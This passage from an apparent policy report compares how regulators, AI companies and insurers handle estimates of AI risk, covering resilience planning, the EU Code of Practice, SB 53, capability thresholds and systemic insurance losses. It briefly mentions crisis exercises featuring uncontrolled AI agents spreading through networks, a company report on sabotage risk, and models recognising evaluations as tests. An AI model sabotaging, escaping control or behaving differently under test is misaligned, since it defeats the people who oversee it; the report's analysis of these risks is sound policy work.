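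Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing policy on the probability of extinction, and in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they propose an alternative centred on resilience. They think people who expect superintelligence soon can't simply compromise with people who expect AI to spread gradually, like electricity, because a policy that helps in one case may do harm in the other. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might prevent misuse, but it would also create single points of failure. Measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better tools for defenders would help in either case.

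There is also a commercial argument for spending on recovery. RAND's Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents to become common and argues that countries should compete on the benefits that remain after paying for them. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 to incidents, and another starts two years later but loses only 10. The second country's total net gain catches up six years after the first country started, and is higher from then on. The figures are hypothetical and nobody knows the real costs, but the example shows why spending on recovery needn't put a country behind.

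Some existing rules require resilience. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires banks to test how well they withstand disruption and to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical functions. By contrast, Mengesha finds that AI companies' own policies concentrate on prevention and include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together once prevention fails. He proposes a public registry where each of these groups would record in advance what it would do in a given crisis, so that gaps and conflicts between the plans show up before they are needed.

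Recovery isn't always possible, though. Nobody can restore lost lives, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises in which players took the roles of senior US security officials. They faced a huge cyberattack that turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer networks. The players wanted secure communications, backups for critical infrastructure, and a plan written beforehand, but many thought that by then an effective response might be nearly impossible. The designers made the scenario severe, so the exercises provide little evidence about how likely such a crisis is. They do suggest that resilience can supplement prevention but not replace it when harms spread quickly and can't be reversed.

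### What current rules do with estimates

In some industries, regulators set numerical limits on risk. UK guidance on industrial safety treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an activity should normally impose on a member of the public. Rules for AI contain no comparable limit.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring estimates. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each systemic risk, as the Act defines the term, signatories agree to model how the harm could come about and to estimate its probability and severity, in numbers or in words. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods without defining them, and that researchers don't agree on what those methods are.

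Signatories then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They assign it to a tier, using tiers they define themselves, mainly by what the model can do, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk isn't acceptable, they have to take further measures, which may include withholding or withdrawing the model. The Code doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

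SB 53 relies more on disclosure. The largest developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. They have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophe by deaths and financial damage, but it doesn't limit how probable one may be or specify how developers should assess the risk.

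AI companies mostly base these decisions on capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), a model is rated "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Models rated "High" need safeguards before release, and those rated "Critical" also need them during development. Companies also publish reports on particular risks. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage to be very low but not completely negligible. Readers can examine Anthropic's reasoning, but they can't tell whether "very low" means one in 1,000 or one in a million.

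| Rule or policy | Estimate of risk | Numerical limit on probability | Main basis for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK industrial safety guidance | In numbers | Yes | Estimated risk of death |
| EU Code of Practice | In numbers or words | No | Tiers set by the company, mainly by capability |
| SB 53 | Method left open | No | The company's published framework |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not required in numbers | No | Capability levels |
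| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | In words | No | Judgement |

Companies have good reasons to base decisions on a model's capabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capabilities but harder to apply, because risk estimates are so unreliable. They recommend that companies use limits on risk to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. A company can test whether a model helps a novice with a laboratory task much more easily than it can estimate how many people will die as a result. Mengesha and colleagues add that a commitment to act once a model crosses a threshold doesn't require anyone to predict when that will happen.

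But a capability threshold still depends on an unstated estimate. When a company decides that a model may help a skilled chemist but not a novice, it makes assumptions about how many novices would try and how much harm they would do. The threshold also depends on tests that a model may recognise as tests. Hacker and colleagues' objection to the AI Act also applies, because a model's capability has little to do with how many organisations rely on it.

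### What insurers will cover

Insurers must price a risk or refuse it, so their policies are some evidence of what people can estimate. Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than their makers promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for AI errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI claims. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

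One reason for the caution is that losses from a shared model arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from AI. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the firms' losses are independent, a one-in-200-year loss is about $127 million. If the firms all use one model that fails for all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss, so the insurer would need about 80 times as much capital if the firms shared a model, even though the expected loss is the same.

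Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers may therefore cap or exclude coverage for systemic losses, so the price of a policy for one firm's chatbot is a poor guide to systemic risk.

Governments have helped cover losses when private insurers withdrew from similar risks. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 the US Congress committed the federal government to sharing the largest losses with them. A similar scheme could keep insurance for AI available, but taxpayers would bear part of the cost of a shared failure. AI companies would also have less reason to prevent such a failure unless they paid for the protection.
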